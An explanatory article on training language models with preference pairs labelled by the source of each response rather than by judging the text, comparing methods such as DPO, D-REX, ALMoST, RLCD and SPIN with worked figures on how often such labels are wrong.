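# Preference labels based on how a response was generated

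## What it means to rank a response by its source

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus. They then train it on examples of good answers and, in most recipes, on comparisons between answers. Each comparison uses a preference pair, which is two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Usually a person or another language model, known as a judge, reads both responses and decides which to mark as chosen. Some developers instead label the pair without having the responses read. They know that one response came from a large model and the other from a small one, or that one came from a careful prompt and the other from a careless one, and they mark the response from the better source as chosen.

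A source label is based only on where the two responses came from, while a judged label is based on a comparison of their texts. A response's generator is the model that wrote it, together with that model's prompt and settings. The student is the model that trains on the pairs.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair of responses that illustrates the difference. The prompt is a school arithmetic problem. A girl brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 pupils, including herself, with one teacher and one aide. Three pupils are off sick and everyone present gets a cupcake, so how many are left? The larger of two Qwen 2.5 models, with about 3 billion parameters, counted 24 pupils and two adults, subtracted 26 from 30 and got the correct answer, 4. The smaller, with 1.5 billion, wrote a tidy numbered plan but left out the adults and got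 6.

A person who checks the arithmetic will choose the answer 4. A competent judge, asked to score each response from 1 to 5, should give that answer the higher score. The size rule also ranks the answer 4 first, but only because it came from the model with 3 billion parameters rather than the one with 1.5 billion. The rule doesn't use the content of either response. If the small model had remembered the adults and the large one had forgotten them, the person and the judge would both switch to the small model's response, but the size rule would still rank the large model's response first.

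### How a student learns from a pair

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest kind of training, doesn't need pairs of responses. It takes a prompt and one response, and raises the probability that the student model would write that response. If the response is worse than what the student would have written unaided, imitating it tends to make the student worse.

A preference pair carries relative information. The chosen response need not be good, only better than its partner. (On another prompt in the same dataset, about when humans first settled the world, the chosen response is longer and better organised than the rejected one, and it places the Levant in Europe.) To learn from such comparisons, developers often train a reward model, which gives any response *y* to a prompt *x* a single score *r(x, y)*. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov,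 Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 2.0 and 0.6 give the first response about an 80% chance of being preferred, and so do scores of 12.0 and 10.6. Training adjusts the reward model to make the dataset's labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the student to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

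Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the reinforcement-learning problem just described and note that its best solution has a known form: the ideal student's probability for a response is the starting model's probability multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The constant β sets how costly it is to drift. Turned around, that equation expresses the reward through the probabilities, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley-Terry uses only differences between two responses to one prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the student itself:

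$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula π_θ is the student, π_ref is a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the student before training, and *y_c* and *y_r* are the chosen and rejected responses. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, by an amount that depends on how strongly the student's ordering of the pair conflicts with the label. At first the student and the reference are identical, so every pair counts equally. Later, pairs that the student orders against their labels count for more. This weighting is sensible when the labels are right, but it gives a wrong label extra force if the student has come to order the pair correctly.

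Neither loss takes a label's origin as an input. Judged labels and source labels are both given to the loss as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so training treats both as judgments of the text.

### Which sources people have ranked

Researchers used this idea with simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to chatbots. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) trained a program to copy a demonstrator, ran it with increasing amounts of random noise, and ranked the less noisy runs above the noisier ones. *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranked language model responses by the size of the model and by the number and quality of the example conversations in its prompt. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) kept the model fixed and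 varied only the instruction.

Other rules rank a response above an earlier or weaker attempt at the same prompt. Direct Principle Feedback, a 2024 method, has a model revise a draft to follow a stated principle and treats the revision as chosen. SPIN, the method of *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), ranks responses from an existing fine-tuning dataset above responses to the same prompts from the model being trained.

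| Ranking rule | Named method | How the pair arises |
|---|---|---|
| Larger over smaller model | Delta learning (Geng and colleagues) | Two models of one family answer the same prompt |
| Better over worse prompt | RLCD (Yang and colleagues) | One model answers twice, once steered towards a trait such as harmlessness and once away from it |
| More over fewer examples | ALMoST (Kim and colleagues) | Models answer after seeing different numbers of sample conversations |
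| Less over more added noise | D-REX (Brown and colleagues) | A copied policy acts under different amounts of random disturbance |
| Revised over first draft | Direct Principle Feedback | A model rewrites a draft to fit a principle |
| Human or teacher text over the student's own | SPIN | The student attempts a prompt that already has a reference response |

Revised responses can also be used for training without being ranked above the originals. The survey *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes imitation learning from language feedback, in which a model refines several drafts and the student is then trained with SFT to imitate the best refined one. The loss doesn't use the unrefined drafts as rejected responses, so the method creates no source label.

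Someone still has to rank the sources, and the ranking is not always obvious. Kim and colleagues used five generators built on Meta's LLaMA models. They ranked a 30-billion-parameter model given three example conversations of their own design first, above the same model given five from earlier work. One of their rules favours more examples and another favours better ones, so they settled the order by hand. That one judgement ordered the two generators' responses for every prompt, where an annotator would make thousands of judgements about individual responses.

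### From an average to a single pair

All six rules infer that generator A's response is better than generator B's in a particular pair because A is usually better than B. The premise may be very well supported. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model averages 57.5 across the eleven benchmarks that Geng and colleagues used, and the smaller Qwen model averages 45.8. But an average over many prompts doesn't establish which response is better for one prompt, which is what the label claims. Kim and colleagues, who relied on the inference, wrote that their assumptions "are often wrong" because a prompted model's output varies by chance. The premise can also be false. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects to D-REX that performance may not fall steadily with added noise in more complex domains.

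Suppose A and B each answer 100 prompts, and a careful reader prefers A's response on 80 of them. The source rule marks A's response as chosen on all 100, so 20 of the labels are wrong, and the rule gives no way to tell which.

A source can give the better response on most prompts and still have lower average quality. If A's response is better than B's by one point on 80 of 100 prompts and worse by five points on the other 20, A wins 80% of the time, but B's average quality is 0.2 points higher. The quality gap, meaning how much better the chosen response is than the rejected one, can refer to a whole dataset or to a single pair. Neither figure determines the other, so any mention of the gap needs to specify which one it means.

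Ties complicate the count further, because a source label can't record that two answers are equally correct. One prompt in the Qwen data asks for a plain yes or no, and both models correctly answer yes. The larger model adds a short justification, and its response becomes the chosen one. Some readers would welcome the explanation, and others would mark it down for ignoring the format.

This middle ground can be large. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, built source-labelled response pairs from seven pairings of a larger and a smaller model, using school mathematics and questions that require searching for evidence. When they checked the final answers against the known correct ones, exactly one response was right in only 17.6% to 23.6% of pairs. In the rest, both were right or both were wrong. Where only one was right, the label based on model size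 was correct 84.5% to 89.1% of the time on the search questions, but only 66.3% to 66.8% of the time on mathematics.

Those percentages are consistent with each other. If a share *s* of pairs is separable and a fraction *p* of the labels on them is right, the chosen responses beat the rejected ones in average accuracy by *s*(2*p* − 1). With a fifth of pairs separable and two thirds of their labels right, the advantage is a little under 7 percentage points, and Sun and colleagues measured 6.3 to 7.7 on mathematics. They found a similar advantage in every model pair they tried, even though one in three labels is wrong among the pairs the answer key can check. Responses with the same wrong answer may also differ in their reasoning, which this check cannot detect.

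### Random errors and systematic differences

The effect of the 20 wrong labels depends on which pairs they affect. If the errors are random, unrelated to anything in the prompts or responses, then among pairs that differ in the same way, about 80 in every 100 push the student in the right direction and 20 push it back. The net push is 60, compared with 100 for perfect labels, but it is still in the right direction, and more data makes that direction easier to detect.

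Some evidence from robotics suggests that learners can tolerate such errors. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) reports that the reward-learning method T-REX still performed fairly well with up to around 15% of its pair labels wrong. But the experimenters created those errors by swapping neighbours in a ranked list, so the mistakes fell mostly on pairs of similar quality. This is an easier test than 20 errors scattered over all 100 pairs.

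A systematic difference between the sources is another matter, and it can do harm even where every label is right. Suppose A formats its responses with bullet points 90% of the time and B does so 30% of the time, for reasons unconnected with quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how well such a feature predicts the label when the same two generators supply every pair and write independently of each other. The accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the two rates:

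$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert 0.9 - 0.3 \rvert = 0.8$$

The careful reader, by comparison, agrees with the source labels on 80 pairs out of 100. Someone who simply picks the response with bullet points, and tosses a coin when both or neither have them, will do just as well. The labels alone don't favor the reader's standard over the bullet-counter's, and in practice the student will probably learn some of each. If A used bullet points 95% of the time and B 25%, the bullet-counter would match 85 labels, more than the reader.

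Bullet points in this example are a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the label but isn't what the label is meant to reward. More data from the same two generators does not help, because their habits differ in the same way however many pairs are collected. A reward model trained on source labels learns to recognise authorship, giving high scores to text that A is much more likely than B to have written. Quality affects the score only to the extent that A and B differ in it.

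Wrong labels can also cluster on one kind of prompt. Geng and colleagues tested their generators against jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into dropping its safety training. The order of the two Qwen models reversed, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaging 71.1 for resistance and the 3-billion-parameter model 57.6. The size rule is therefore likely to rank the less safe response higher repeatedly on such prompts. An overall error rate of 20% would not reveal this, because the labels could be near-perfect on arithmetic and mostly wrong on safety.

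### Why developers use source labels anyway

The plainest reason is money. Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, has a typical judged recipe. Its developers began with about 271,000 prompts and, as Geng and Lambert (2026) describe in *Research in the Wild*, collected responses from a pool of 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored the responses. Geng and colleagues put the bill for that scoring at roughly $10,000, or a little under four cents a prompt. A large company would hardly notice the sum. For a university group it is a serious expense, and it recurs whenever the group changes its generators and wants fresh labels. With a source rule the scoring bill is zero. (Geng and colleagues also cut the computation for generating responses to about 6% of the original, but that saving came from using small generators, which a judged recipe could use as well.)

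Human labels take even more effort. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI project that needed 33,000 human comparisons, as well as 13,000 demonstrations written by people.

Yang and colleagues explain why a cheap judge model often works poorly. If one model answers the same prompt twice, the two responses tend to be about equally good, and a weak judge is bad at telling them apart. In their example, a user wants help smearing somebody. Both responses from a 7-billion-parameter model go along with the request, and a judge of the same size gives them probabilities of 0.42 and 0.58 of being the better one. That margin was at the 60th percentile of their judged data, so more than half of the labels rested on smaller margins. When the developer instead asks for one harmless and one harmful response, the two are likely to differ visibly, and the label depends on which request produced each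 response. The judge also has to process both responses at once, which takes more compute when they are long. Strong judges have flaws too. Curci and colleagues cite research in which length, formatting and a response's resemblance to the judge's own writing all swayed the verdict.

Sometimes no better judge is available. Kim and colleagues wanted to train a model without relying on proprietary systems, which at the time included the strongest judges. Geng and colleagues consider tasks beyond present human expertise, where neither a person nor an existing model could reliably judge which of two responses is better. It may still be possible to tell which of two generators is better, for instance because one is a deliberately weakened copy of the other.

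## How often the better source gives the better response

Testing whether the better source gives the better response requires a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the source. Chatbot conversations rarely provide one. Video games and simulated robot tasks do, because the program computes a score, so they offer the cleanest test.

### Adding noise where the true score is known

D-REX, the method that ranks behaviour by added noise, starts from a few recordings of a mediocre player. A neural network learns to copy them by predicting the player's action in each situation, which is called behavioural cloning. The copy then plays at several noise levels. At noise level ε, it acts at random with probability ε and otherwise follows what it learned. Brown and colleagues trained a reward model on the ranked runs, then used reinforcement learning to train a new player to earn that reward.

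Their argument for the ranking rests on counting mistakes. Suppose the copy picks the best action with probability β at each of *T* steps, and there are so many possible actions that a random choice is almost never the best one. The expected number of mistakes is then

$$T\,\big(1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

With 1,000 steps and β = 0.6, the plain copy makes about 400 mistakes, the half-random version 700 and the fully random one 1,000, so mistakes rise steadily with noise. But the label is about the score, and a mistake can have no effect on the score or can end the game.

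Brown and colleagues therefore also measured the true scores, on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. The average score fell almost steadily as noise increased, until it reached the level of random play. This supports the premise that the better source gives better responses on average. But they plotted means and error bars, which don't show what share of individual pairs were in the right order.

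Two of their practical adjustments suggest where the ranking was weak. For the robots, they discarded any pair of synthetic runs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3. With 20 evenly spaced levels, that removes 85 of the 190 possible pairings of levels. In most of the Atari games, a copy with no noise would often get stuck. In Breakout, for instance, it might never launch a new ball after losing one. A little randomness got it moving again, contrary to the rule that less noise means better play, so the lowest noise level in the Atari training data was 0.02 instead of zero.

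The trained players beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The exception was Pong, where the trained player averaged −9.5 and the demonstrator 3.7.

*Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2020) repeated the noise test on five Atari games and five robot tasks, this time starting from well-trained agents. As noise increased, scores followed an S-shaped curve: they stayed flat, dropped steeply, then flattened again. The drop came at different noise levels in different tasks. This curve fitted the scores with an average *R*² of 0.996, against 0.812 for the relationship that D-REX assumes. Because the curve only falls, these ten tasks give little support to the objection in *Imitating the Imperfect*, though that objection was about more complex domains. However, two noise levels on the same flat stretch produce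 nearly equal scores, so a label based on which is noisier is close to random.

Chen and colleagues also proved that the labels discard the size of the differences. Take one run at each of three noise levels, with learned rewards *r*₁, *r*₂ and *r*₃ from least to most noisy. The middle reward appears in only two terms of the training objective:

$$\log \sigma(r_1 - r_2) + \log \sigma(r_2 - r_3)$$

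With the highest and lowest rewards fixed, this sum is largest when the gaps are equal, so the middle run gets a reward halfway between the other two. Noise levels of 0%, 1% and 100% therefore give the same rewards as 0%, 50% and 100%, even though a run with 1% noise is probably almost as good as a clean one.

In their tests, the reward that D-REX learned ranked runs correctly 79.4% of the time for the two-legged robot HalfCheetah, 80.2% for the one-legged Hopper and 68.1% for the four-legged Ant. Their own method, which estimates the curve before fitting the reward, scored 85.4% to 88.0%. These figures measure the reward after training, so they combine errors in the labels with errors in learning and are only a rough guide to how often the noise rule itself was right.

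### ALMoST and its rule of thumb

Language models have no built-in score, so when Kim and colleagues built ALMoST in 2023, they had to use a rule of thumb that favours larger models with more and better examples. They based it on earlier findings by researchers at Anthropic, who reported in 2021 that people tended to prefer larger models to smaller ones, and models with longer prompts to models with shorter ones.

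Most of their generators used example conversations from the Anthropic work, known as HHH for "helpful, honest and harmless". For the top-ranked generator they wrote their own versions, called Faithful, which had longer answers and paid more attention to format. In one conversation, a user asks whether it matters to add salt when making spaghetti. The HHH assistant asks whether the user means the cooking water, while the Faithful assistant replies at once with a numbered list.

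The full ranking, from best to worst, was:

1. 30 billion parameters, three Faithful examples
2. 30 billion parameters, five HHH examples
3. 13 billion parameters, three HHH examples
4. 7 billion parameters, three HHH examples
5. 7 billion parameters, one HHH example

Each generator answered about 10,000 prompts, which a language model had written from ten seed prompts. The five responses to each prompt make ten pairs, or roughly 100,000 in total. Kim and colleagues trained the reward model on only 13,687 pairs, because they found the raw labels so noisy that training on them became unstable.

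Their first filter used keywords and length. It removed responses that contained or began with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It then kept a pair only if the chosen response was longer than the rejected one or longer than *M* − *S*/2, where *M* and *S* are the mean and standard deviation of the response lengths for that prompt. For example, when asked for facts about the moon, the 13-billion-parameter model replied "What would you like to know?", while a 7-billion-parameter model gave a couple of sentences of facts. The size rule wrongly labeled the question as the better response, and the length filter removed the pair.

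A long, confident, wrong answer easily passes this filter's keyword and length tests. When asked for the most widely spoken language in South America, the top-ranked generator said Spanish, then added 410 million speakers to 17.7 million and got 537 million. A 7-billion-parameter model answered only "Spanish." The rule ranks the first response higher despite its arithmetic error.

The second filter was a reward model trained on about 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites whose users vote on answers. Kim and colleagues kept a pair only when this model scored the response from the better source higher. ALMoST's final labels therefore depend partly on a judgment of the responses themselves, made by a model trained on people's votes.

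Kim and colleagues also tested the rule of thumb directly. They had each generator answer 80 questions and asked GPT-4 to compare each answer with one from Alpaca-7B, an open model. GPT-4 tends to favour whichever answer it reads first, so they ran every comparison in both orders, which gave 160 verdicts per generator.

| Generator | Place in ALMoST's ranking | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
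| 30B, three Faithful examples | 1 | 77 | 13 | 70 |
| 13B, three Faithful examples | not used | 59 | 19 | 82 |
| 7B, three Faithful examples | not used | 52 | 14 | 94 |
| 30B, five HHH examples | 2 | 39 | 21 | 100 |
| 13B, three HHH examples | 3 | 17 | 17 | 126 |
| 7B, five HHH examples | not used | 15 | 17 | 128 |
| 7B, three HHH examples | 4 | 12 | 14 | 134 |
| 7B, one HHH example | 5 | 12 | 15 | 133 |

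With the same prompt, larger models won more often. The prompt mattered even more than size. The 7B model with the careful prompt won 52 times, while the 30B model with the ordinary prompt won 39 times, so ranking the two by size alone would have put them in the wrong order. The margin is modest for 80 questions, and the two were never compared directly, but the prompt's effect is clear at every size. ALMoST avoided this conflict between size and prompt because it gave the Faithful prompt only to the largest model.

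The premise has almost no support at the bottom of the ranking. The 7B model did equally well with one example and with three, yet the rule always chose the response written with three.

Reward-model accuracy gives a more indirect check. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on their filtered pairs and tested it on human choices between chatbot responses, which Anthropic had collected to measure helpfulness. The model agreed with the human choice 65.2% of the time, or 63.3% without the Stack Exchange filter. In the ablation that removed the length and keyword filter, agreement fell to 55.5%, below the 59.4% achieved by always picking the longer response.

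So the ranking of sources wasn't enough by itself to produce a useful reward model. It's also hard to say how much the ranking contributed to the final 65.2%, since a reward model trained on Stack Exchange pairs alone scored 63.7%. Kim and colleagues point out that 65.2% is 90% of the 71.8% they got by training on the full human dataset. But chance is 50%, so training with the source labels gained 15.2 points over chance, about 70% of the 21.8 points gained with the human dataset.

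The length filter may also not work as intended. Kim and colleagues designed it to avoid teaching a bias towards length, but it can only remove pairs in which the chosen response is no longer than the rejected one, so the remaining pairs favour longer responses even more. They note that the reward model beat the longer-response baseline. This shows that the model learned something besides length, but it could still be biased towards longer responses.

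ALMoST used this reward model twice. First, a 30B model wrote four candidate responses at each turn of a simulated conversation, and the reward model picked the best. ALMoST then trained a 7B model on about 20,000 of these conversations by SFT, followed by reinforcement learning against the same reward model. Human raters preferred the resulting model to Alpaca 55% of the time and to Dolly-v2, a model trained on human-written answers, about 59% of the time. Its average score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell to 28.9, from 31.3 for the original LLaMA model.

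### Agreement with a judge

A more recent figure seems to support the size rule more strongly. Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o relabel the pairs from their two Qwen models by scoring the responses, and its choice matched the size rule on 80.5% of pairs. They called this surprisingly accurate and, for context, cited an estimate by Dubois and colleagues (2023) that GPT-4 agrees with human annotators about 65% of the time.

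The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the size rule does better than a strong judge. One is how often the rule agreed with GPT-4o on pairs chosen to have a visible gap in quality, and the other is how often an earlier model agreed with people on other responses. Any two reasonable judges will agree more often when one response is plainly better.

Suppose, though, that the 65% did apply to the Qwen pairs. A label from the size rule matches the human choice in two cases: when rule, judge and human all agree, or when the judge disagrees with both of the others. If *n* is the share of pairs in the latter case, then

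$$\text{rule–human agreement} = 0.805 + 0.65 - 1 + 2n = 0.455 + 2n$$

The judge disagrees with the rule on only 19.5% of pairs, so *n* lies between 0 and 0.195. This means the size rule could match people from 45.5% to 84.5% of the time, a range that runs from worse than a coin toss to much better than GPT-4.

If GPT-4o matched people's choices only 65% of the time, and its errors were unrelated to the rule's, even a rule that always matched people would agree with GPT-4o on only 65% of pairs. The actual agreement was 80.5%, so either GPT-4o matches people more than 65% of the time on these pairs, which is quite likely, or it and the rule tend to make the same mistakes. The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

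Better checks exist for some cases. Yang and colleagues compared RLCD's labels with human ones. Sun and colleagues tested the size rule on school mathematics, and it was right in only about two thirds of the pairs they could decide with an answer key. They used different models, so their result doesn't contradict the 80.5%, but it is a reason not to assume that figure holds for other tasks. The distinction mattered less for Geng and colleagues' purpose, since training on either set of labels gave similar benchmark averages.

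### How clean are judged labels?

It would be unfair to hold source labels to a standard that judged labels don't meet. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) audited five open datasets that developers use for DPO. They scored both responses in every pair with an independent reward model of about 8 billion parameters, and counted how often the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets, TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, it did so in only 70% to 80% of pairs, so by this measure the other 20% to 30% are in the wrong order.

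Most of these labels came from judging the responses rather than from a source rule. UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4, HelpSteer's scores were averaged for each response, and TuluDPO is the Tülu 3 data that GPT-4o scored. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about judged labels. The size rule disagreed with GPT-4o on 19.5% of the Qwen pairs, and in the audit, judged labels disagreed with another judge about as often or more often. The pairs differ too much to compare the two kinds of label fairly, but a developer who uses a judge shouldn't expect an error-free dataset.

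Disagreement also doesn't show whether the label or the auditing model is wrong. The auditing model is much smaller than GPT-4 and was trained on preference datasets that also contain errors. Djuhera and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a second reward model, so a quirk of one model is less likely to explain the results. Many of the disputed pairs may be near ties, where reversing the label is hardly an error. In HelpSteer, for example, the difference between the two scores clustered around zero.

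The fifth dataset, which contains only code, had fewer disputed pairs. Djuhera and colleagues suggest that missing features and syntax errors are easier for people and reward models to spot. Source rules are probably also most reliable when the weaker source fails in obvious ways.

They used the audit to build a new dataset, UltraMix, which keeps only pairs where the reward model agrees with the existing label. ALMoST's second filter works the same way, but here the labels mostly came from judges. With 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, UltraMix raised the average score of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to 56.0, compared with 54.0 for TuluDPO. They also selected for well-written prompts and adjusted the balance of tasks, and no single filter was enough to explain the gain. The result is consistent with misordered pairs doing harm, but doesn't measure how much.

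### When the trusted source is a person

Some source rules, including SPIN's when people wrote the reference responses, rank human writing highest. Machine translation is a good test of this ranking because the field has long treated professional translations as the standard.

*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) compared the human reference translations in FLORES-200, a widely used collection of parallel sentences, with translations by GPT-4 and by ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters. The comparison covered five languages, each into and out of English, with 2,009 sentences per direction. Two automatic metrics, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored each translation against the source sentence without using the human reference. The figures below give the share of sentences for which the system's translation outscored the human one.

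| System and direction | KIWI-XXL | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, into English | 79.4% | 54.3% |
| ALMA, into English | 73.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, out of English | 49.1% | 38.1% |
| ALMA, out of English | 42.2% | 35.5% |

If the metrics are right, a rule that always preferred the human reference would mislabel most of the pairs translated into English and well over a third of those translated out of English. But the two metrics differ widely, with one scoring GPT-4's version above the human one on almost four in five sentences and the other on only slightly more than half.

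XCOMET scores also show a real case in which the source with the higher average has the lower win rate. For translation into English, GPT-4 averages 94.7 and ALMA averages 92.7, but ALMA beats the human reference more often.

The large difference between directions may be partly due to how the dataset was made. FLORES consists of sentences originally written in English, which translators then rendered into other languages. For translation into English, the "human reference" is therefore the original text, and the supposed source is a translation that may contain mistakes. Xu and colleagues give an example about Haiti's electoral council, the CEP. The original English sentence is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years," meaning the fifth such council of Michel Martelly's presidency. In the Chinese version, Martelly is selected for the council for the fifth time. GPT-4 and ALMA both translated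 that faithfully, and Xu and colleagues count their output as superior because it also spells out the abbreviation. The output is a better translation of the Chinese sentence than the reference is, but it repeats the Chinese version's mistake about Martelly.

The figures for translation out of English don't have this problem, and in them the systems still win between 35% and 49% of the time. If the metrics are roughly accurate, this shows that human text isn't reliably better sentence by sentence. Xu and colleagues labeled their own training data by score rather than by source. For each sentence, they averaged the two metrics for the human translation and both machine translations, then made the highest-scoring translation the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response.

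They then tested whether the trained model had improved or had only learned to score well on the metrics. When they rebuilt the training data with one metric alone, scores rose on the other metric as well. They also added a metric from a different family, because the first two are related, and had four bilingual speakers rate 400 pairs of translations from Chinese. The average rating rose from 4.86 before training to 5.16 after, on a scale from 0 to 6. This supports using the metrics as a training signal. However, the raters compared two versions of the model with each other, not with the human references, so the win rates in the table still depend only on the metrics.

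### What an audit can miss

Human ratings of those translations matter because an automatic judge can share a bias with the rule it is checking. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the larger model's response is longer 80 times, but each model gives the better response 50 times. A judge that always picks the longer response will agree with the size rule on 80 pairs, even though neither has any information about quality. A second judge that also favors length would produce the same misleading agreement. Only a check with different weaknesses, such as an answer key, a game score or a careful human reader, could reveal the problem.

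Even a perfect audit checks only whether the labels are right, and a student can learn the wrong thing from correct labels. This happened when Brown and colleagues trained players on Atari games. Less noisy runs generally scored higher, but the learned reward often included a small bonus for staying alive. Some trained players then sat at the start screen and collected that bonus indefinitely. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four runs in which the player did nothing and ranking them below all the others.

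Brown and colleagues also trained players on a fixed reward of one point per time step, to see how much survival alone could explain. In Beam Rider these players scored about 5,580 and D-REX scored 7,220, so trying to survive was enough to get much of D-REX's score. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, they scored 0 and 1. D-REX scored 248 and 801, so in those games it had learned more from its ranking than how to survive.

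Correct labels can also add little to training. In one dataset, Xu and colleagues created the rejected responses by randomly deleting words from the chosen translations and swapping adjacent words. Such labels should almost never be wrong, but training on them raised the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English only from 82.7 to 83.1. The same method reached 85.7 when the rejected responses were real translations that had scored lower. The dataset with damaged translations would very likely have scored higher in an audit of label accuracy, because the metrics used to label the real translations often disagreed with each other.

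## Training on contrasting prompts and revised drafts

Damaging good translations at random produces labels that are almost always right, but a student model learns little from them, probably because real translators seldom make such mistakes. RLCD, the method of Yang and colleagues, instead gets its rejected responses from a language model. The model answers each prompt twice, once when told to behave well and once when told to behave badly, so the rejected response is something a model might plausibly write.

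### How RLCD builds its pairs

Yang and colleagues started with a version of LLaMA that had not been trained as an assistant. For each task, they took about 40,000 conversations that end just before the assistant's next turn and made two copies of each. They added a short bracketed description to the tag that marks this next turn, such as "harmless response" in the positive copy and "harmful response" in the negative one. To widen the contrast, they gave the assistant's earlier turns the opposite description.

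LLaMA then continued both copies. RLCD marks the continuation of the positive copy as chosen and the other as rejected, without scoring either one. Yang and colleagues followed the standard recipe from there, training a reward model on the pairs and then using it to train the student by reinforcement learning. They tried pairs written by LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, but the student was always the 7B model.

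They give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt must be more likely than the negative one to bring out the trait the developer wants, and the two prompts should otherwise look as alike as possible.

Wording the two prompts similarly helps prevent the reward model from learning shortcut features. If the positive prompt were a long, courteous paragraph and the negative prompt a blunt line, the chosen responses would probably be longer and more courteous too, and the reward model would learn to reward length and courtesy along with harmlessness. When the prompts differ by a single word, most such traits should be about equally common in the chosen and rejected responses.

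Yang and colleagues found that this rule often deserved more attention than the first, because training amplifies even a slight hint. When their harmlessness prompts mentioned politeness, the student quickly learned to open most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions. Matching the wording couldn't have prevented this, because politeness was part of what the prompts asked for and a stock phrase was the easiest way to provide it. In a separate run with prompts about harm alone, the student often avoided harm by writing replies that had nothing to do with the conversation.

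### Results against judged labels and imitation

Yang and colleagues tested RLCD on three tasks: replying harmlessly in conversations that often contain offensive text, replying helpfully to requests for advice, and outlining a story from a premise. They compared it with two alternatives. In the first, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), LLaMA answered the same plain prompt twice and judged which response was better. In the second, they trained the student by SFT on only RLCD's positive responses.

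For each comparison, people rated 200 pairs of outputs on an eight-point scale. The two average scores add up to 9, so 4.5 each is a tie. RLCD's score is listed first.

| RLCD compared with | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged labels, 7B data | 5.62 / 3.38 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 5.97 / 3.03 |
| Imitation, 7B data | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 5.67 / 3.33 |
| Judged labels, 30B data | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 | 4.76 / 4.24 |
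| Imitation, 30B data | 4.80 / 4.20 | 5.72 / 3.28 | 5.78 / 3.22 |

RLCD beats training on judged labels by a wide margin when a 7B model supplies the data, but barely when a 30B model does. It beats imitation at both sizes on helpfulness and outlines, so the student gained something there that the positive responses alone didn't provide. Some of that gain may come from reinforcement learning itself, since the imitating student had only SFT. On harmlessness with 7B data, imitation did just as well as RLCD.

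They also tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. For harmlessness with 7B data, RLCD's reward model agreed with people 52.4% of the time and the one trained on judged labels 35.6%. With 30B data the figures were 55.9% and 45.7%. RLCD's 52.4% is barely better than chance, so most of the 7B gap comes from how badly the judged labels did. Reversing every choice of a reward model that is right 35.6% of the time would make it right 64.4% of the time, so the 7B judge's labels did reflect a real difference between the responses, but in the wrong direction.

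Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model, when asked which response is "less harmful", may tend to pick the harmful one because the question contains the word "harmful". The judging instructions also included helpfulness as a criterion, which can conflict with harmlessness. Both methods did better on the helpfulness pairs, and the gap between them was smaller. With 7B data, RLCD scored 64.4% and judged labels scored 60.6%. With 30B data, the scores were 66.7% and 66.2%.

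Labels that agreed with people's judgments didn't guarantee a good student either. When Yang and colleagues added worked examples to the 30B judge's prompt, its agreement with people on harmlessness rose to 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's. But the student trained on those labels collapsed into a stock reply. When a user mentioned having just flown from Los Angeles to Atlanta, it apologised and wrote that it wasn't sure how it could help.

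### Relabelling the same pairs

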